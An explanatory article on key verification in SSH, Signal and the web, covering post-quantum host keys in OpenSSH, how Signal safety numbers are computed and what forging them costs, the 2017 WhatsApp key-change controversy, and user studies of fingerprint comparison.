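SSH needs post-quantum algorithms both for agreeing on the session secret and for host key signatures. Key agreement was more urgent because an eavesdropper can record a session today and decrypt it once a quantum computer can break the key exchange. Since October 2025, OpenSSH has warned users whose connections lack post-quantum key agreement. Host keys could wait longer because a forged signature is useful only while a connection is being set up, so breaking a host key in 2035 doesn't let anyone impersonate the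 server in 2026. In July 2025 the OpenSSH developer Damien Miller told a user that he still had "no concrete plans" for post-quantum signatures, though he thought a hybrid scheme fairly likely (Miller, 2025, *Plans for post-quantum-secure signature algorithms for host and public key authentication?*).

That scheme arrived a year later. It combines Ed25519 with ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard, so a forger would have to break both. OpenSSH (2026) added it as an experiment in version 10.4 in July, turned off by default. OpenSSH (2026) enabled it in version 10.6 in October, under the name ssh-mldsa44-ed25519. Anyone who had tried the experimental version had to generate new keys. A follow-up release also let certificate authorities sign host certificates with the hybrid scheme, according to Debian's *Accepted openssh 1:10.6p2-1~bpo13+1 (amd64 source) into stable-backports* (2026).

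On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. gHale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reported that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. Officials saw no immediate threat, but researchers expected the attacks to improve, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Three days later, the AI company Anthropic (2026) and its competitor OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards, and both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027 instead of several years from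 now.

They didn't name the algorithms, so nobody outside can tell whether RSA, ECDSA or Ed25519 host keys are at risk. OpenSSH's developers reacted within days anyway. On 3 December, Miller made the hybrid scheme the first choice for signatures, followed by ECDSA with a 384-bit key (P-384), and a day later he added a stronger hybrid that is not yet on by default. These changes are in the development version, according to rueda's *Cryptography changes in OpenSSH (in OpenBSD -current)* (2026). The key-generation program also switched its default from Ed25519 to P-384, according to Linuxiac's *OpenSSH Adopts New Cryptographic Defaults* (2026). Miller seems not to have known the reason for the statements either, since he referred in a post to "whatever motivated" them, so the switch shouldn't be read as a hint that Ed25519 is the broken one.

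If one of these algorithms fails, every stored key of that type becomes like GitHub's leaked one. An attacker could work out a server's secret key from its public key, so a match in known_hosts would no longer prove the server's identity. Public keys are easy to collect because servers send them to anyone who connects. Neef and Wisiol collected 72,512 fingerprints from the certificate-log sample without logging in to a single machine.

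UpdateHostKeys relies on a server's old keys to authenticate its new ones, so it has to be used before the old keys' signatures can be forged. An administrator can add a hybrid key to files.example.org today and keep the old keys. Laptops with a recent enough version of OpenSSH will then store the new key at their next login. If the administrator waits until forgeries are practical, every laptop will have to get the new key some other way.

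After the laptop picks up the server's new hybrid key, its known_hosts file still has the old one, and the client will accept either. An attacker who can forge the old kind of key can offer only that one. The laptop is safe once it refuses the old algorithm altogether, but then it can't connect to servers that haven't upgraded. Ylonen and Lonvick wrote in 2006 that if an algorithm broke, it would be easy to switch to another without changing the base protocol. That has been true of the protocol, but changing the keys stored on millions of clients is much slower. Certificates need less work, since the administrator would only have to install one new root key on each laptop and issue one new certificate for each server.

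The other ways of delivering a key may weaken at the same time. DNSSEC and web certificates still rely mostly on RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the family that includes ECDSA and Ed25519, so a download like GitHub's might be no safer than the key it was meant to replace. SSHFP also isn't quite ready for the new keys, because an IETF draft on using ML-DSA by itself in SSH has only a placeholder for the record's algorithm number. A fingerprint that the administrator reads out over the phone would still work.

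## Signal safety numbers: how they are computed and when they change

An SSH client gets a server's key from the server itself. A Signal app can't rely on getting a key from the recipient's phone, because the phone may be off when somebody first writes to it. Signal's server therefore stores every user's public keys. When Alice installs the app, it generates a long-term key pair, called the identity key, and sends the public half to the server. When Bob first writes to Alice, his app fetches her key from the server, then encrypts his messages so that Alice's phone can decrypt them but the server can't.

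Anyone who controlled the server could undo this by giving Bob a false key and acting as a man in the middle. Yen (2026), in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, considers this very unlikely because the attacker would have to be an outsider who got past the security of major cloud providers or a privileged insider targeting a particular account.

Bob's app stores the first key it receives for Alice. WhatsApp (2016), which uses Signal's encryption protocol, lists this as a step in setting up a conversation. This is TOFU again, but the attacker can be much better placed than one on an SSH user's network. Signal's server takes part in every first contact and carries every later message, so whoever controls it can stay in the middle indefinitely. If the attacker already controls the server when Bob first writes to Alice, the p of the earlier model is 1. Alice and Bob therefore need an out-of-band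 check for the first contact, and Signal provides the safety number for this purpose.

### From two keys to sixty digits

Every one-to-one chat has a safety number of 60 digits, and Alice's phone and Bob's phone should show the same one. Each phone computes 30 digits for each person. The white paper from WhatsApp gives the method in outline, and an older copy of Signal's code, *Update libsignal-protocol v1.1.5*, fills in the details. For Alice's half, the app does the following:

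1. It joins a version number, Alice's public identity key and an identifier for her account.
2. It adds the public key again at the end and computes the SHA-512 hash of the whole, which is 64 bytes long.
3. It adds the public key to that hash and hashes the result, and keeps doing so until it has computed 5,200 hashes in all.
4. It takes the first 30 bytes of the last hash and cuts them into six blocks of five bytes.
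5. It reads each block as one large number and keeps the last five digits, with leading zeros if necessary.

For example, a block with the bytes 58, 127, 2, 193 and 158 represents the number 251,238,990,238, and the app keeps the last five digits, 90238. Six such groups make up Alice's 30 digits. The app computes Bob's half in the same way, puts the smaller half first and joins the two. Without the sorting, each phone might put its owner's half first, and the two screens would differ even when all the keys were right.

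A 2025 copy of Signal's desktop code still uses the count of 5,200. The identifier used to be the user's phone number, but Signal changed it so that people could start a chat knowing only a username. According to an in-app notice copied out by a user named NicoCharrua, the new numbers use account IDs instead, and the comparison covers exactly the same public keys.

In *Safety number updates* (moxie0, 2016), Moxie Marlinspike, who founded Open Whisper Systems, Signal's developer at the time, gives two reasons for including the identifier in the hash. Including it makes tables of precomputed hashes useless, since an attacker would need a separate table for each account. It also helps against "unknown key share" attacks, in which, for instance, somebody registers another person's public key under their own account.

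### What a forgery would cost

To impersonate Bob to Alice even after she has compared all the digits, an attacker needs a key pair of their own that produces Bob's 30 digits. There are 10³⁰ possible values, so the attacker has to try about 10³⁰ key pairs, at 5,200 hashes each:

log₂(10³⁰ × 5,200) ≈ 99.7 + 12.3 = 112

Forging one person's digits takes about 2¹¹² hashes. AndrolGenhald calculated this in *Why iterate 5200 times when computing Safety Numbers in Signal?* (2018) to explain a comment in Signal's code that 5,200 iterations give more than 112 bits of security. A hypothetical facility computing 10²¹ hashes a second would need about 165,000 years. An attacker between Alice and Bob needs two forgeries, because Bob's phone must also show the right digits for Alice.

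Most of that protection comes from the 30 digits. The repeated hashing adds only about 12 bits. The cryptographer Trevor Perrin pointed out on a mailing list that adding many more would take much more computation, because each further bit doubles the work for the user's phone as well as the attacker's computer (Perrin 2017, *Question regarding Whatsapp/Signal Safety Numbers*).

Breitmoser (2017) complained that the two-part design wasted effort. Alice compares 60 digits, but 30 of them depend only on her own key and reveal nothing about Bob. Someone who forged Bob's half could also use it against everyone Bob talks to. Breitmoser's alternative was to hash both keys together into a single 30-digit number.

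Perrin answered that a combined hash would have to be about as long anyway. With separate halves, the attacker has to find a false key that produces Bob's exact 30 digits. With a combined hash, the attacker only needs Alice and Bob to see the same number, and can vary the false keys on both sides until they do. If the combined hash had 30 digits and the attacker generated 10¹⁵ false keys for Alice and 10¹⁵ for Bob, these would form 10³⁰ pairs, and about one pair should match. This would take only 2 × 10¹⁵ × 5,200, or roughly 10¹⁹, hashes, which the imaginary facility would finish in a hundredth of a second. Breitmoser accepted the point.

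All these figures assume that people compare every digit. Joe (2017), on the same list, described overhearing a group of friends who were trying out Signal and read out only some of the digits. Joe wondered why different people kept saying the same numbers. The numbers repeated because a person's 30 digits are the same in every chat. If Alice and Bob compare only the first ten digits and the attacker knows it, a forgery takes around 10¹⁰ tries, or about 14 hours at a billion hashes a second.

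### Comparing numbers and marking a contact as verified

If Alice and Bob are together, Alice can scan the QR code on Bob's screen, and the app compares their safety numbers. If they are apart, they can read the twelve groups of five digits aloud over the phone, or send the number by email or another messaging app, but not in the Signal chat they are checking.

Earlier versions of Signal showed each user's fingerprint in hexadecimal. Marlinspike gave several reasons for replacing it. Hexadecimal doesn't work in every alphabet, while all the languages Signal supports have digits. The new format is also half as long. People associated the word "fingerprint" with the police and with unlocking their phones, so they thought it was secret. Alice and Bob had four strings and two QR codes between them, and user studies found that people often got the comparison wrong. (A later section covers such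 studies.) Some users posted their fingerprint online and forgot to update it when they changed phones. Friends who checked against the old one first concluded that somebody was intercepting their messages, and later that the whole system was unreliable.

In the redesign, Signal put both users' phone numbers in the QR code so that the app could recognise when somebody had scanned the wrong contact's code. People then posted screenshots of their codes on Twitter, unaware that they were publishing phone numbers. Marlinspike called this a mistake, and Signal removed the numbers.

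After comparing safety numbers with Bob, Alice can tap "Mark as verified". According to Signal's help page, this puts a checkmark by Bob's name on her phone only, and the checkmark stays until she removes it or the safety number changes. If the number changes, Alice has to approve the change before she can send Bob another message.

The app lets Alice tap the button without comparing anything. If she does, she gets TOFU, and the app refuses to send after any key change, much like SSH's "accept-new" setting. If the app has already stored a false key, the checkmark will mark that key as verified.

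### Notify or block

People's keys change far more often than servers' do. When someone registers with Signal again after reinstalling the app or changing phones, the app generates a new identity key, which changes the safety number in all of their chats. A direct transfer from the old phone keeps the existing keys, as Techlore's *How to Verify Signal Safety Numbers* explains. But if somebody has 50 contacts and each registers again every three years (invented figures), that is about 17 key changes a year, nearly all of them innocent.

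When a contact's key changes, an app can block the conversation until the user approves the new key, or it can show a notice and let messages through. Signal always blocked the conversation until November 2016. Many users told Signal that they wanted to know about changes without having to stop for them, so Marlinspike announced an "advisory" mode that only showed a notice in the chat. The mode was off at first, but Signal intended to make it the default for new users if the trial went well.

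WhatsApp had already chosen to keep sending messages when a contact's key changed, and notified only users who had turned on a setting. On 13 January 2017, the Guardian described this as a backdoor. The claim came from Tobias Boelter, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Other outlets soon repeated it, including Fortune, under the headline *WhatsApp Apparently Has a Dangerous Backdoor* (Samuelson, 2017).

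Boelter's attack concerned messages in transit. Alice sends Bob a message while his phone is off. Whoever controls the server pretends that Bob has a new phone and supplies a key of their own. As Technology Decisions' *No backdoor in WhatsApp, say experts* summarised the report, Alice's app then encrypts the waiting message again with the new key and resends it. Alice can't prevent this. If she has turned on the setting, she sees a notice, but the message goes out regardless. (Signal doesn't resend such messages, so they are simply lost.)

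moxie0 (2017), in *There is no WhatsApp 'backdoor'*, replied the same day. Keys change whenever people replace their phones, Marlinspike argued, and every encrypted messenger has to deal with that somehow. WhatsApp's app never resends a message once it shows the double check mark for delivery, so the attack can't reach old conversations. The server also has no way of knowing who has turned on the notices or compared security codes, so an attacker who substitutes a key always risks getting caught. Marlinspike thought notices without blocking were appropriate for an app with over a billion users. Blocking could even make things worse, because the server would find out who had the notices turned on, and therefore whom it could safely attack.

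Many specialists took Marlinspike's side. The writer and academic Zeynep Tufekci drafted an open letter asking the Guardian to retract the story, and well-known cryptographers joined in, according to *WhatsApp Has No Back Door* (Nelson, 2017). But Boelter maintained that the server could issue a key under WhatsApp's control without anyone knowing, as Threatpost reported in *Why WhatsApp’s ‘Backdoor’ Isn’t a Backdoor*. The security researcher evilsocket also objected, arguing in *Thoughts on WhatsApp E2E Encryption* (2017) that security is real only if it is the default. *There's No Backdoor in WhatsApp. Just a Weakness That Could Be Exploited* (Umer, 2017) took a middle position.

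The critics were right about the weakness, but "backdoor" was the wrong word for it because it suggests a secret way in, built on purpose. Marlinspike wrote that the sender can detect any interception, but that holds only for senders who have turned on the notices, and they find out too late to hold the message back. The double check mark is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the delivery confirmation travels through the same server. Commenters on *WhatsApp Security Vulnerability* (Schneier, 2017) noted that if an attacker held back the confirmations, messages Bob had already read would still count as undelivered, and Alice's app would resend them after the key change. One commenter replied that Alice would at least see which messages her app had resent, if she cared to look.

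The risk of getting caught is a decent deterrent against mass surveillance but a very poor one against an attack on a single person, such as a journalist who has never turned on the notices. Suppose that 1% of users turn them on and that one in ten of those users follows up on a given notice. An attacker who targets 1,000 people then has a 63% chance of getting caught at least once, compared with 0.1% for an attacker who targets one person.

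Marlinspike's point about leaking information is a good argument against making blocking optional. Whenever Bob really got a new phone, the server could detect whether Alice's app resent her message at once or waited for her approval, which would reveal her setting without an attack. If every app blocked, as Signal's had until a few weeks earlier, waiting would reveal nothing about her settings. The remaining objection to blocking for everyone is the nuisance, which is considerable when a billion people keep replacing their phones and nearly every key change is innocent.

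In June 2017, Signal was testing further changes in response to feedback on the advisory mode, according to Engadget's *Signal tests changes to how users verify secure contacts* (2017). Now, when a contact's key changes, the app shows a notice for most contacts and blocks only for verified ones. In the earlier model, a is 1 for an unverified contact because the app accepts every changed key, whereas OpenSSH would refuse to connect by default. For a verified contact, a depends on how the user responds to the app's prompt.

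This rule seems sensible. Someone who has compared numbers has good evidence that the old key was right, so a conflict with it deserves more attention, and people who verify only a handful of contacts won't be interrupted often. The drawback, which Marlinspike raised, is that a pause after a genuine key change could give the server a hint that Alice had verified Bob.

Few people want to compare 60 digits again each time someone gets a new phone. WhatsApp's owner, Meta (2023), conceded that checking the long code is cumbersome. Signal and WhatsApp now also offer automatic checks against a public log, which a later section describes.

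### What a match does not show

A matching safety number shows that Alice's phone and Bob's phone are using each other's real keys. Signal warns that the number "does not verify anyone's identity", but says on the same help page that a match means you are communicating with the right person. Both statements are true if Alice scans the code on a phone she can see in Bob's hand. If someone emails her the matching digits, she knows only that the sender has access to the phone at the other end.

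Impostors can also pass the test. Users choose their own profile names, and Signal doesn't verify them. Help Net Security's *Signal responds to phishing attacks with new in-app security warnings* describes the reminders Signal added about this after scammers posed as Signal itself. If a stranger opens an account under the name Bob and Alice accepts the message request, her safety number will match the stranger's.

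A match also doesn't show Alice who is holding Bob's phone today. A thief with the unlocked phone has Bob's keys, and spyware on the phone can read messages after the app decrypts them. Linking a computer to the account doesn't change the safety number, so if Bob links an attacker's computer by mistake, his contacts won't notice.

If an attacker instead takes over Bob's account by registering his phone number on another handset, the new installation generates a new key and the safety number changes. Yen notes that even automatic verification can't detect this takeover, because the new key does belong to the account. Alice has to contact Bob some other way and ask, but she is alerted only by the same notice she would get if he had bought a new phone.

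## Whether people compare fingerprints

A safety number protects Alice from a false key only if she compares it with Bob's, and an SSH host key's fingerprint likewise protects her only if she checks it. She has to try to make the comparison, find and complete the check, and notice if the numbers differ. Most experiments cover only one or two of these steps, and someone who compares digits perfectly in a laboratory may never open the right screen at home.

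### Whether people try

The best-known evidence on whether SSH users compare fingerprints is Gutmann (2011), *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?*, which concludes that they don't. Gutmann planned to test whether people would accept a false fingerprint that closely resembled the right one, and considered running the test at two large organisations with several thousand computer-literate users. Gutmann first asked their IT support staff how many users had phoned or emailed over the past several years to verify a server's key when it changed. The staff couldn't recall or find a record of a single case. Gutmann dropped the experiment because the verification rate for similar fingerprints couldn't be lower than zero.

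This evidence is very informal. Gutmann doesn't name the organisations or say how many keys had changed, and the staff relied partly on memory. Users might also have asked a colleague or looked at the key stored on another machine, and support would never have heard about it.

Still, since staff remembered no calls to support about changed keys, such calls were probably very rare, at least in these two places. Suppose that 3,000 users each saw one changed key, and that the staff would have remembered anyone who asked about it (both assumptions are invented). If one user in a thousand normally asked, the chance of no calls would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

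Attackers could exploit this habit with a program called ssharpd, which intercepted an SSH connection and offered a different version of the protocol from the one the server used. The two versions had separate keys, so the client had no stored key to compare and showed its mild prompt for a new server instead of the warning about a changed key. The attack worked even on users who had connected to the server before, as long as their client still accepted both versions.

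There is little direct evidence of how many of the billions of people who use messaging apps check fingerprints. Häring, Grohs and colleagues recruited 18 people for a laboratory study in October 2023 (*Can Johnny be a whistleblower?*, 2024), and 15 of them had never checked a contact's safety number in any app. The sample is tiny, and 11 of the 18 had never used Signal, but the result fits what Gutmann heard.

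Skipping the comparison can be reasonable. Nearly every key change has an innocent cause, as the calculation for SSH showed, and a person with little to hide may have better uses for the time.

### Finding and completing the check

For *When SIGNAL hits the Fan* (2018), Schröder, Huber and colleagues staged a man-in-the-middle attack on 28 computer science students in Vienna. They presented the study in July 2016, when Signal still showed two hexadecimal keys with no instructions for using them.

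Each student used Signal to chat with "Bob", a member of the research team in another room. Partway through, the researchers started the attack. The student's next message failed to send, and the app reported that Bob had a new identity key. In the instructions, the researchers asked the students to verify Bob and mentioned that they could call him into the room at any time.

Four students accepted the new key without reading the message. Eight never reached the page that showed the keys. Thirteen called Bob in, but only seven compared keys with him correctly. Of the 21 who failed, 13 believed they had succeeded. Six of those 13 thought accepting the new key was the verification, and four had met Bob or asked him questions.

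These students had a lot of help, since they had been told to verify Bob and he was sitting next door. In a pilot with six members of the researchers' own groups, who had less guidance, nobody compared keys, and the participants disagreed about what "verify" meant.

Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Is that you, Alice?*, tested pairs of friends. One friend had to send the other a credit card number using WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger, in varying order. The researchers told 12 pairs to make sure that they were talking to each other and that nobody else could read their messages. Only two of those pairs ever compared keys. They did so in five of the 12 pairs' 36 attempts, a success rate of 14%.

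The other ten pairs did try to verify each other. They listened for a familiar voice, turned on video or asked about things only the friend would know. One of the two successful pairs had begun with an ordinary phone call in Korean. These checks are good ways to catch an impostor, but they don't expose a man in the middle who merely passes messages along. If Alice asks Bob where they first met, the attacker forwards the question to the real Bob and his answer back to Alice.

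Another 24 pairs read a few slides before they started. The slides explained that a hacker could intercept their traffic, that each app assigns keys to people, and that both friends should see the same key. They didn't show where in the app to look. The success rate rose to 79%. (If a pair failed on its first app, the researchers counted the failure but then told the pair to look for the check, which may have helped with the other two apps.)

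That figure overstates secure checking, because a pair could succeed by sending the key through the chat it was supposed to be checking. Vaziripour and colleagues recorded which methods the pairs used and rated some of them less secure. A pair could use several methods, so the total number of uses of secure methods is only an upper limit on how many pairs checked securely.

| App | Pairs that completed the check (of 24) | Pairs that used a secure method, at most |
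| --- | --- | --- |
| WhatsApp | 19 | 13 |
| Viber | 23 | 23 |
| Facebook Messenger | 15 | 8 |

By this stricter standard, the success rate was at most 44 out of 72, or 61%. Viber did best because it showed the keys only during a call that the user started from the verification screen, so nobody could paste them into a chat. But the call ran through Viber, so its value as a separate channel depended on the friends recognising each other's voices.

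Pairs took a long time to find and complete the check, even after reading the slides. Vaziripour and colleagues report averages of 3.2 minutes to find it and another 7.8 to complete it. Neal (2021), writing for the encryption project Sequoia PGP, gives 4.6 minutes for the second part, which would make 7.8 the total. That seems more likely, since the paper's chart shows the finding time as part of the completion time. Zappala, a co-author of the paper, also lists an erratum and a corrected version in his lecture slides, *Signal*. Eight minutes is still far too long for a check that a person with 50 contacts might have to repeat 17 times a year.

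Vaziripour and colleagues summarise other small studies with similar results. In 2016, Herzberg and Leibowitz tested 39 people on four apps. Most failed at first, but about three-quarters succeeded after further instruction. Assal and colleagues gave 20 people ChatSecure, an app with three kinds of check. Only 20% succeeded in comparing fingerprints and 30% in scanning a QR code, but 85% succeeded when the two people had to enter a secret they both knew. That check resembles the questions people ask each other anyway, except that the app ties the answer to the keys.

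In *Action Needed! Helping Users Find and Complete the Authentication Ceremony in Signal*, Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2018) added prompts to Signal and simplified the procedure for comparing keys, which researchers call the "authentication ceremony". They tested the new version on 30 pairs, who had no training and only a small bonus for behaving securely. Participants found and completed the ceremony faster than in ordinary Signal. According to Häring and colleagues, the redesign led 90% of people to the ceremony, compared with 30% for Signal's existing design.

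Many of these users remained unsure what the check was for. If the numbers ever differ, a user who is only following a red banner has no particular reason to stop. Prompting everybody also takes up people's attention in conversations that don't need protecting. The redesign solved the problem of finding the check, but an app with a billion users probably wouldn't accept these drawbacks.

### Noticing a mismatch

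If Alice compares the two fingerprints, she will probably notice at once if an attacker has picked a false key at random, because its fingerprint will be completely different. But the attacker can generate many keys and keep the one whose fingerprint looks most like the real one, which is called a near match. People tend to look hardest at the beginning and end of a fingerprint, so the attacker matches those parts first and leaves the differences in the middle.

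Each additional matching digit makes an attacker's search ten times longer for decimal fingerprints and 16 times longer for hexadecimal ones. Gutmann prints two SSH fingerprints, one real and one false, that both start with 86:9c:cc and end with d7. Matching those eight hexadecimal digits takes about 16⁸, or 4.3 billion, tries, which is a little over four seconds at a billion tries a second. An attacker can generate the keys quickly because they don't need to be secure, and Gutmann mentions a free tool that generates them and finds a match.

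How often a near match fools people depends a lot on the format. *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations* (Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues, 2016) tested six ways of writing a fingerprint as text with 1,047 participants, by far the largest sample of any of these studies. People caught more attacks when the software showed the fingerprint as sentences than as digits, hexadecimal or mixed letters and numbers. They also found the sentences easy to use, but trusted them less, according to Vaziripour and colleagues. This may be because a string of odd sentences doesn't look like a serious security measure.

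Joshua Tan and colleagues compared eight fingerprint formats in 2017, including pictures. Participants compared pictures quickly and liked them, but were relatively easy to fool with them. Häring and colleagues report that attackers in that study succeeded 6% to 72% of the time, depending on the format. People often checked only part of a fingerprint. By contrast, participants in *Performance and Usability of Visual and Verbal Fingerprints* (Livsey, Petrie and colleagues, 2021) made few mistakes when comparing fingerprints made of words, either by eye or aloud.

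Most apps still use digits or hexadecimal. Signal chose digits because every language it supports has them, which is a fair reason, but it concerns who can read the number, not how well they compare it.

The length of the number also matters. In *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability*, Turner, Shahandashti and Petrie (2023) showed people two simulated phone screens side by side and asked whether the numbers matched. Each person saw numbers of 20, 40 or 60 digits, laid out like Signal's. Of the 20 pairs, 12 were identical, four were unrelated, and four were near matches that differed only in one group of five digits just past the middle. Turner and colleagues excluded anyone who accepted an unrelated pair, leaving 162 participants.

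At 60 digits, the length Signal and WhatsApp use, people accepted 43.5% of the near matches. They rejected only 2% of identical pairs. Turner and colleagues compared their results with those of earlier studies, including a 2009 study of very short codes by Kainda and colleagues.

| Study | Digits | False matches accepted | Median time per comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kainda and colleagues | 6 | 0% | 5 seconds |
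| Turner and colleagues | 20 | 13.2% | 5.1 seconds |
| Dechand and colleagues | 34 | 6.3% | 9.5 seconds |
| Turner and colleagues | 40 | 30.9% | 6.3 seconds |
| Tan and colleagues | 48 | 35% | 8.1 seconds |
| Turner and colleagues | 60 | 43.5% | 8.0 seconds |

The studies used different set-ups, so small differences between rows don't mean much. The error rate in the study by Dechand and colleagues is unusually low compared with the others. Turner and colleagues suggest that its participants were paying closer attention, which would also explain why they took longer than people who had 60 digits to compare.

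People differed sharply in how well they caught near matches. If everyone had the average 43.5% chance of accepting each one, independently of the others, only about 4% would have accepted all four (0.435⁴). In fact 31% did, while 39% caught all four. Some people seem to read the whole number, while others seem never to look at the middle. Telling a user that the check works a bit more than half the time would therefore be misleading. For many people it works nearly always or hardly ever against this kind of forgery, and they may not know which group they are in.

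The 43.5% also has to be weighed against the computation needed for such a good forgery. The attacker in this experiment had matched five of the six groups in one person's half of the safety number. With Signal's repeated hashing, that takes about 2⁹⁵ hashes, compared with 2¹¹² for a perfect match. The hypothetical facility that would need 165,000 years for a perfect forgery would still need about 20 months for this one. Turner and colleagues are right that the safety number gives less security than its designers intended, but an attacker without such a facility would more likely produce a number that matches the real one in only a few places.

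People who compare the numbers at all are good at rejecting an unrelated one. At 60 digits, they took a median of 3.4 seconds to reject an unrelated pair, compared with 10.7 seconds to confirm an identical one, because they could stop at the first difference. Everyone in the final sample had rejected all the unrelated pairs, because Turner and colleagues excluded the 22 of 184 people who finished (12%) but got at least one of those pairs wrong. Some of those excluded were presumably paid participants clicking through as fast as they could, but real users do that too.

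These laboratory tasks were easier than real comparisons in one respect, because the two numbers sat next to each other on a large screen. If Bob sends Alice his safety number by text message, she has to read part of it in one app, remember it, switch to Signal and compare. Maliheh Shirvanian and colleagues studied this kind of remote comparison in 2017 and found it error-prone. Häring and colleagues attribute this mainly to having to switch apps and remember the number. Reading the number aloud during a call avoids the switching.

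Laboratory participants also see far more attacks than people do in everyday use. In the study by Turner and colleagues, eight of every 20 comparisons were mismatches, whereas a Signal user could check contacts for years without seeing one. People who have never seen a mismatch may well look less carefully. A journalist protecting a source may look more carefully, and the experiments can't show which effect is bigger.

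### What people do after noticing

Even a user who sees the mismatch may not draw the right conclusion. In the Vienna study, the app notified seven students that verification had failed. One said, "Well great, and now what?" Schröder and colleagues report that only three of the seven suspected an attack, while three others thought the app was broken.

Häring and colleagues examined this step more closely than earlier experimenters did. Their 18 participants played whistleblowers living under an authoritarian government and had to send secret files to three journalists. Each participant had the journalists' business cards, which came from a trusted source and carried a safety number, a QR code or the names of online accounts. A red banner in the app pointed to the checks. Participants would earn €3 for each correct decision but lose the whole bonus if they made a single wrong one.

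Every journalist was an impostor, and every check failed if a participant did it properly, so the only safe choice was to send nothing. Seven of the 18 participants sent the files to at least one impostor.

Four of those seven noticed that the numbers didn't match and asked the "journalist" about it in the same chat. The impostor replied with the number the app was currently showing, so the numbers now matched, and sometimes claimed to have reinstalled Signal. That excuse works well because it is usually true. Of the other three failures, one participant clicked too fast, one was under stress, and one gambled on the bonus after time ran out.

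In the pilot, two people wrongly verified one journalist and then asked that contact for another journalist's safety number. They had started with a direct check but ended up relying on transitive trust, with an attacker as the intermediary.

The study's results differ somewhat from earlier findings. With a clear motive and a banner to guide them, nearly all participants attempted a check, and most noticed when it failed. The main problem was now how they responded to the failure. The scenario made giving up unusually hard, since participants could use only Signal, while a real whistleblower could have telephoned the newspaper. One participant also remarked that it seemed strange for all three journalists to be unsafe.

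Another recent approach has software compare the fingerprints. *Automating Key Fingerprint Comparisons in Secure Mobile Messaging Apps* (Alatawi and Saxena, 2025) describes a modified version of Signal in which Bob sends his safety number by text message and also speaks it during a phone call. Alice's phone reads the message, transcribes the speech and compares both with its own number. In the paper's tests, the software never accepted a wrong number or rejected a right one.

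Those tests show that a phone can compare 60 digits reliably, but not that more people would start the check, which remains optional. Bob can also let his phone read the digits aloud in a synthetic voice. This is less tedious for him, but unless he and Alice also talk, they lose the main advantage of a phone call, which is that she knows his voice.

### Whether a few careful users protect everyone else

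Defenders of optional checks can reply with Marlinspike's argument for WhatsApp that an attacker who can't tell which users check always risks getting caught. A few careful users might then deter attacks on everybody. Häring and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They think encryption without any checking already protects people fairly well against mass surveillance, because an attacker has little to gain from such surveillance and is likely to get caught.

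Let q be the chance that a given victim checks the key, recognises the attack and raises the alarm. The experiments suggest that q is small. In Vienna, seven of 28 students compared keys correctly, and three of those seven suspected an attack, about 11% of the 28. But all the students had been asked to verify Bob. If only one user in a hundred would try without being asked (an invented figure), q is about 0.1%. If the victims act independently, an attack then has a 10% chance of being exposed if it targets 100 people and a 66% chance if it targets 1,000, and it would almost certainly be exposed if it targeted 10,000.

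A few careful users can therefore deter an attacker, but only one who fears exposure. A company like WhatsApp's owner would suffer badly if somebody caught its servers handing out false keys, but a police force may not mind if the news comes out once it has what it wanted. In November 2018, the Dutch police announced that they had decrypted 258,000 messages from the encrypted messenger IronChat. Dutch journalists concluded that officers had most likely replaced the users' keys. Comparing keys would have revealed the attack, so either very few users compared them or those who did failed to stop the others from sending messages.

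The alarm also comes too late for people the attacker has already reached. If q is 0.1% and the attacker targets victims one after another, the attacker can expect to get through roughly 900 of them before one objects. A single objection may not be enough, because the person who raises it has to convince others that the mismatch wasn't caused by a new phone, a bug or a misread digit.

Careful users are also unevenly spread. They are probably cryptographers, security staff and people with reason to worry, and an attacker can guess who many of them are. An attacker who wants to read ordinary people's messages loses little by leaving out the most obvious ones. If that removes nine-tenths of those who would check, the chance of exposure in an attack on 1,000 people drops from 66% to about 10%.

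Other people's fingerprint checks don't protect a single target who never checks. If Alice's neighbour compares keys with their own contacts, the server can give the neighbour genuine keys and still give Alice false ones. The attacker also has time to study a single target, and can be fairly confident that someone who has never used Signal before, or who says in an interview that security is too complicated, won't check.

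Häring and colleagues therefore think that checks matter most for people such as dissidents, whistleblowers and government employees, who can't rely on the deterrent that protects everyone else. They have the best reason to spend eight minutes on a check, but the whistleblower experiment suggests that they also need to know beforehand what to do if the check fails, and above all that they shouldn't ask for an explanation in the same chat.

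With SSH, whether one careful user can help the others depends on where the attacker is. An attacker close to files.example.org intercepts everyone who connects to it, so a single user who phones the administrator to check the key can uncover the attack for all of them. If the attacker controls one employee's home router, only that employee receives the false key, so only that employee can catch it.

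## HTTP Public Key Pinning: what the site sent and what the browser did

On the web, software can do the key comparison that people skip. HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP) let a website specify which public keys a browser should expect on later visits, and the browser then checked for them automatically.

HPKP addressed a weakness in the certificate system, which lets any authority a browser accepts issue a certificate for any site. Kranch and Bonneau report in *Upgrading HTTPS in Mid-Air* that browsers at the time trusted hundreds of root keys.

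### Pins inside the browser

Chromium Blog's *New Chromium security features, June 2011* (2011) announced that Chrome 13 would accept certificates for Gmail from only a few certificate authorities. That August, Chrome warned a user in Iran about a certificate for google.com from DigiNotar, a Dutch authority that was not among them. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”* (Prins, 2011) reported that intruders had created the certificate in July and that users at about 300,000 IP addresses, over 99% of them in Iran, had encountered it.

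A user who reports a false certificate can offer evidence that others can check, because the certificate has its issuer's signature on it. Someone whose Signal safety number doesn't match has no comparable evidence.

Although he worked on Chrome's pins, Adam Langley called building them into the browser "a crappy, dangerous solution". He explained in *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail* (Langley, 2011) that this was possible only because Chrome updates reached nearly everyone quickly, so Google could correct a wrong pin. In a browser that people seldom updated, a wrong pin would remain in place.

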